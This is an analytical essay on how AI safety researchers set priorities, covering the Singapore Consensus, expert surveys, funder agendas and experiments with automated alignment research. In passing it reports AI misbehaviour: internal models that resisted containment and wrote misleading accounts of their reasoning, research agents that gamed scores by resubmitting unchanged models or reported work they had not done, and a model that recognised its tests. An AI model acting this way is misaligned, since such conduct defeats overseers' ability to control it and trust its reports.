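By November 2026, some people inside the laboratories were much more worried. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it.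 Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. It added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because it is also responsible for how its own staff use the model. Dobbe would probably agree with the last point, since it concerns how a model is used and not only how it behaves in tests.

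Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models or the tests. Still, her report counts against the optimists' picture of smooth progress, because she writes that recent advances shocked researchers. It doesn't show that iteration has failed, because developers who find a dangerous model in testing and withhold it are doing what the optimists expected, as long as they can also control it inside the company.

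People disagree partly about how much risk can remain once a problem counts as solved. Dalrymple's estimate fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told Transformer's readers that he thinks companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Reducing a 5% risk by a factor of a million would leave one chance in 20 million. Someone with Dalrymple's numbers could call alignment mostly solved even though the remaining risk was still very far above Russell's standard.

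### What agents can do with a benchmark

AI agents now do research, which may change which problems on a safety list get solved first. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, agents will make the fastest progress on the list's well-posed problems.

In an experiment from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) chose ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading a survey of earlier work, proposing ways to train a small model, trying them and sharing their results.

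The researchers scored the agents on how much of the gap they closed between the model's original performance and a perfect result. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the results, so an agent that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance on general tests. This setup avoids the main problem described in *Safetywashing*, because the agents had to improve a given model and couldn't switch to a more capable one.

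The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

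In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These are large gains for little money, but the problems are not solved. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents tended to converge on one approach, much as AI researchers did once benchmarks dominated their field, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance.

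### The problems that agents leave behind

Reward hacking and scalable oversight were both on the 2016 list. Chen and colleagues could include reward hacking because it has benchmarks. They left out work such as scalable oversight because people can't easily tell whether an attempt at it has succeeded. They also warn that agents have no goal to work toward when a failure is new or rare and nobody has written a benchmark for it.

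Other experiments from 2026 suggest that agents struggle with this kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) describes a test in which nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents hadn't done or numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

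A clear measure of success doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently developed. The best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area, even though code is fairly easy to test. Agents seem to do best when they can both check results quickly and succeed by improving on known methods.

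Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute fear that AI agents will only appear to solve the remaining problems, which they consider a greater danger than slow progress. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results.

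Someone then has to combine the results into an overall estimate of risk. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a model that is secretly pursuing its own aims. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but one in ten if they share a flaw and always fail together. Agents built on the same model may well share flaws, and training them to please human reviewers favours mistakes that reviewers don't notice. People make errors of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find.

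The order in which problems are solved can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose a list has ten problems. Eight have good benchmarks and account for 5% of the total risk each, while the other two are hard to define and account for 30% each. If agents solve the first eight, the list is 80% complete but 60% of the risk remains. A company that wanted to release a model could truthfully say that 80% of the listed problems had been solved.

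Solving the easier problems first isn't a mistake in itself, and it could free people to work on the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. Much of the remaining work would then be what Herbert Simon called structuring a problem, which agents aren't yet good at. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which the research group METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

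## How far AI safety researchers agree on priorities

People who disagree about what would solve an AI safety problem may still agree that someone should work on it. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore to list the research priorities they shared, and a second meeting updated the list a year later. Other groups have asked specialists to score problems, offered grants for work on their own lists, or sorted problems by who should deal with them.

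### Writing the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell. The committee combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with at least 13 other frameworks, among them lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Everyone at the meeting received the draft. They came from 11 countries and included staff of AI companies, government institutes and non-profits. The writers revised the text several times in response to written and in-person comments.

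They call the result a synthesis of points of "broad consensus". The process they describe had rounds of comments but no vote, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone supported an entry or only a bare majority did. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

The writers made agreement easier by avoiding some disputes. They left out research on AI policy, and they defined terms such as "alignment" without claiming their definitions were better than anyone else's. They also tried to include topics that researchers from different backgrounds suggested. Adding a topic takes little away from the other contributors when a list has no budget to divide. People from MIRI, whose leaders had become pessimistic about technical research, could therefore put their names on the same document as people from Meta and OpenAI.

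The document also highlights research that competitors could share without losing much, such as reports of serious accidents. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information. This is a sensible place to start, because an accident report from one company may prevent an accident at another. But if supporters show commitment by what they give up, agreement on research that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment.

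### What changed in a year

The second meeting took place in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee returned, and six more people joined them. But only about a fifth of the 94 ordinary contributors named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 edition had contributed the year before, although many organisations took part again through different people. Staff of four large Chinese companies (Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei) appeared for the first time.

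Turnover among participants brings in new knowledge, but it may weaken commitment to the results. Astronomers accept an unwelcome ranking partly because they expect another survey. Someone who attends a single meeting has less reason to accept a disappointing result. The Singapore process hasn't tested this yet, because its list has no strict order and so disappoints few people.

The most visible change was in the coverage of societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It grew from a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on controlling AI systems in 2025 to one of four main chapters in 2026, because growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

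Part of this growth came from moving existing material. Much of the text on methods for tracing AI-generated images and identifying AI models moved from the control chapter to the new one with few changes. Other material was new, such as research on how outsiders could learn what AI companies do with models they use only internally. Someone who compared only the tables of contents would overestimate how far contributors had changed their minds.

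The editors also gave more weight to three developments:

- **Misuse.** Cyberattacks and sexual abuse images made with AI had increased sharply, so the editors asked for research on both preventing misuse and limiting the damage.
- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and alter these models, and the editors put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can block dangerous requests on its own service, but it can't stop people from removing the safeguards from a copy they have downloaded.
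- **Models that recognise tests.** The 2025 edition mentioned this briefly in a passage on theoretical research. The 2026 edition has a separate entry for it, with the example of Claude Opus 4.6. That model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluators at Apollo Research decided their results weren't reliable evidence of its alignment.

### A collection or a ranking

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's page for the 2025 document, the field needed a prioritized set of research areas that people broadly agree are valuable. The first edition mostly gathered these areas. The second went further by naming the directions that experts considered most urgent in each of seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control.

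That still leaves about 35 urgent directions. A funder who can pay for five projects would get little help choosing between, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking whether AI systems can safely supervise other AI systems. The 2026 editors report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank them, so there was more agreement about what belonged on the list than about what should come first.

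Astronomers also had difficulty ranking scientific questions, so they ranked telescopes, which have costs and launch dates. The Singapore contributors had no such projects to compare, but they could have said how they would divide a fixed, imaginary budget, say $100 million, among the entries. They would then have had to reveal which entries they would give up.

Nobody has to follow either edition. The 2026 editors call their work a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and hope it will inform research funding. No company promised to move staff to a listed problem. American astronomers can't force Congress to follow their surveys either, but NASA must take them into account when it requests funding.

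More research also wouldn't solve every problem on the list. The editors consider the science of child safety comparatively mature and see adoption as the main obstacle. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For problems like these, installing known safeguards may do more good than inventing better ones.

### Asking specialists for scores

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to rank research areas, which earlier overviews had not done. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to score areas they knew well. The 53 who took part gave 546 assessments, an average of about five for each of the 105 areas.

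Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an area was important and that it was tractable. "Important" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. "Tractable" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give a "promise" score of up to 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings of each kind.

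| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of tests and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
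| 4 | Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Respondents clearly preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. The exact ranking of research areas is much less informative than this broad preference. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to about 19.1, dropping it from first place to a tie for fourth. Agent monitoring is a safer choice than its rank alone would imply, because nine people rated it.

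The rankings also depend a good deal on defining tractability as what $10 million and two years could achieve. Controlling access to models scored almost as high for importance as anything on the list, but respondents doubted that this much money and time would achieve much. A government with ten times the money might reasonably put it near the top. The same definition counts against embedded agency, the theoretical problem that MIRI's researchers did much to define, because they never expected quick progress on it.

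### Where the specialists disagreed

Because averages can hide disagreement, O'Brien and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance was lowest, at 0.29, for finding hidden abilities in models, where a typical score was about half a point from the average. It was highest, at 2.80, for building AI systems whose safety people can verify, where a typical score was about 1.7 points from the average on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5.

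Twelve people gave the importance of verifiable systems an average rating of 3.92. Given the variance, many must have considered the work essential and rated it 5, while a few considered it nearly useless and rated it close to 1. A funder who saw only the average might mistake this split for mild support among specialists.

The variance in the scores was also a clearer early sign of the dispute over interpretability than the ranking was. Respondents largely agreed that researchers should validate and apply interpretability methods, which ranked 13th, but were sharply divided over the importance of analysing features and circuits, the work closest to reverse engineering. Nine months after the survey closed, Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering, while Leo Gao defended that goal.

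O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both measures. They take this as a strong sign that useful work is available. But respondents chose areas they had expertise in, and people rarely spend years on a subject they consider unimportant or hopeless.

The survey doesn't measure the value of the 29 areas that received too few ratings. These included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of the 29 was research on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. In a separate study, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds (the Delphi method). MIT Sloan reports that they placed concentrated power among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years, along with competitive pressures, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

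The two studies are compatible, because a serious risk may have no good technical remedy. But they show how the choice of respondents shapes a list. A survey that recruits mainly machine-learning researchers will yield the most information about the problems they study.

### Lists with money or staff behind them

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, can act without general agreement. It consulted experts in universities, companies and non-profits, then published *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which sets out the questions it wanted to fund. The document has three aims: to understand and predict misalignment, to develop tests and remedies that work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another. Each aim has a set of unranked "prioritised questions".

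The agenda covers one year, and applicants could propose other questions that served the same aims. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million, for one to three years. This money gives researchers a reason to work on the questions that the Singapore entries don't offer. The effect may not last, since the NIH scientists who won targeted grants drifted away from the chosen topic within a few years.

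Applications closed on 17 May 2026, the day before the second Singapore meeting began, so applicants could not have used the new consensus, and the meeting's participants could not yet have known which projects would be funded. The funding call and the meeting were two of the field's main attempts to set priorities that year, and a small change of dates would have let each group learn from the other.

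Schmidt Sciences and the surveyed specialists also seem to disagree about overseeing very capable systems. The specialists ranked recursive reward modelling 63rd of 76. In this proposed method, people use AI assistants to help them judge the work of a stronger AI. Schmidt Sciences includes it in a family of techniques that takes up much of its third aim. It argues that most work on these techniques used to be theoretical, but that models have become capable enough for meaningful experiments. If so, the low scores may have been right for early 2025 but out of date a year later.

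There is more agreement on systems of many agents. Every area in this category ranked in the survey's top 30. According to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, Schmidt Sciences later joined Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others in offering grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million for research on the dangers of many interacting agents. The 2026 Singapore meeting also produced a companion report on managing risks from agents. The survey may have influenced these decisions, but the rapid spread of agents would probably have led funders to the subject anyway.

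Anthropic's Alignment Science team published its own recommended directions in January 2025, including work on testing, monitoring, oversight and resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic has the staff, models and computing power to act on such a list without waiting for a grant, though publishing recommendations for the wider field didn't oblige it to do so. The list could also influence research through the Singapore committee, which used it as one of its sources.

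### An Oxford-led list that cites Hilbert

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Hilbert as a precedent for advancing a field by stating its problems. It covers how companies and regulators identify, measure and reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems. The paper follows five stages from existing safety standards: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest.

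Planning standards call for a developer to state what a system is for. The makers of a medical scanner can do this precisely, but it is much harder for the makers of a language model that people use for homework, legal advice and programming.

At each stage, Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into three groups: those on which scientists haven't agreed, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but haven't done it. They also name who is best placed to act, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. This makes their list more useful than an unsorted one, because a funder can see which problems need research and which need enforcement. The Singapore editors' remarks on child safety suggest that this distinction matters.

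The list otherwise has little in common with Hilbert's. Ziosi and colleagues use "problem" more loosely than he did, to include difficulties that people will have to keep managing and disagreements that may be productive. They propose no solutions, and many entries of this kind could never be marked "solved". The list can still direct attention and prevent duplicated work, but nobody could use it to measure progress the way group theorists use the Kourovka Notebook.

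They also warn against reading a short section as a sign of success. An area may have few entries because people understand it too poorly to name its problems. Funders who allocate money by counting open problems would then neglect the areas that most need exploration.

### How evenly researchers cover the problems

The 2025 Shallow Review of technical AI safety, by Gavin Leech and colleagues, goes through the field's current research agendas and notes which long-standing alignment problems each might help with. Many agendas address systems that learn the wrong goals or fool their human supervisors. Far fewer address how people could use a very powerful system without one group imposing its wishes on everyone else.

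Unequal coverage can be reasonable, since some problems may deserve more people and a single good project can achieve more than ten weak ones. The reviewers' labels also show only what an agenda might help with if it succeeds. But this kind of map can reveal gaps that a list of priorities hides, because a problem can appear on every list in the field and still have almost nobody working on it.

### Whether a yearly revision is fast enough

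The Singapore editors revise their list far more often than topologists or astronomers revise theirs. The broad headings of the 2025 edition held up well because researchers still had to assess risks, build safer systems and control them after release.

Some details need updating more than once a year. The 2026 editors say that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, and they expect disruptive cyberattack abilities to spread over a similar period. If the next edition comes a year later, it will be too late to correct those entries. In August 2026, a month after publication, Chen and colleagues reported that AI agents had reduced ten well-known alignment failures at little cost. A student choosing a project that autumn would have wanted to know which entries this made easier.

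The Singapore AI Safety Institute called the 2025 edition a "living document" and said it still welcomed views, but the next full edition appeared 14 months later. Ziosi and colleagues have an online repository alongside their paper, which would allow quicker corrections if somebody maintains it.

Editors could keep the priorities fixed for a year and post new evidence as it arrives. Meeting more often is not obviously better, because consulting 100 people takes time and a new order of priorities every three months would disrupt projects that last for years. Editors would also need to make entries easier to follow from year to year. The section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI was numbered 1.7 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026, so a reader who looks up 1.7 in the 2026 version will find a different subject or none. The Kourovka editors avoid this problem by never reusing a number.

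### One list or many

The main argument for a single authoritative list is that it could create the common knowledge John Wentworth wanted from open problems. Twenty lists can't easily do this, because a hiring committee won't know which of them to respect. Ziosi and colleagues add that separate efforts can duplicate one another and leave people unsure which guidance applies to them.

A reader of *Open Problems* made the opposing case on LessWrong, arguing that each approach has its own problems. Someone who expects to control AI systems from outside needs different answers from someone who hopes to give them good goals. A single list would have to favour one approach or include everything, and the Singapore contributors mostly chose the latter. If they had strictly ranked the problems in their first edition, with complete reverse engineering near the top, many newcomers might have spent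 the rest of 2025 on an aim that a leading team was about to abandon.

Having many lists protects a field only if their authors can make different mistakes. AI safety's lists are less independent than they look. O'Brien and colleagues based their 105 areas largely on a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and others, which the Singapore committee also used as a source. Five of the Oxford-led list's 29 authors also worked on the 2026 Singapore edition, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers. A topic that appears on all three lists therefore doesn't have three independent endorsements.

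This overlap is natural in a small field, and it helps people write consistent documents. But it also means another synthesis of existing lists would add little. A list by people outside the usual group, such as accident investigators, privacy researchers or engineers from countries not represented in Singapore, would be more likely to reveal something everyone else missed.

On present evidence, the variety of lists protects the field more than it harms it. Specialists disagree most about the matters that a single ranking would have to settle, and some of their judgements seem to have gone out of date within a year. The variety does cause confusion, but editors could reduce it without agreeing on a ranking. They could share one register in which each problem has a permanent number and each group records whether it would fund the problem, how highly it ranks it, and why. Newcomers could then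 start in one place and see which problems nearly everyone supports and which divide the field.
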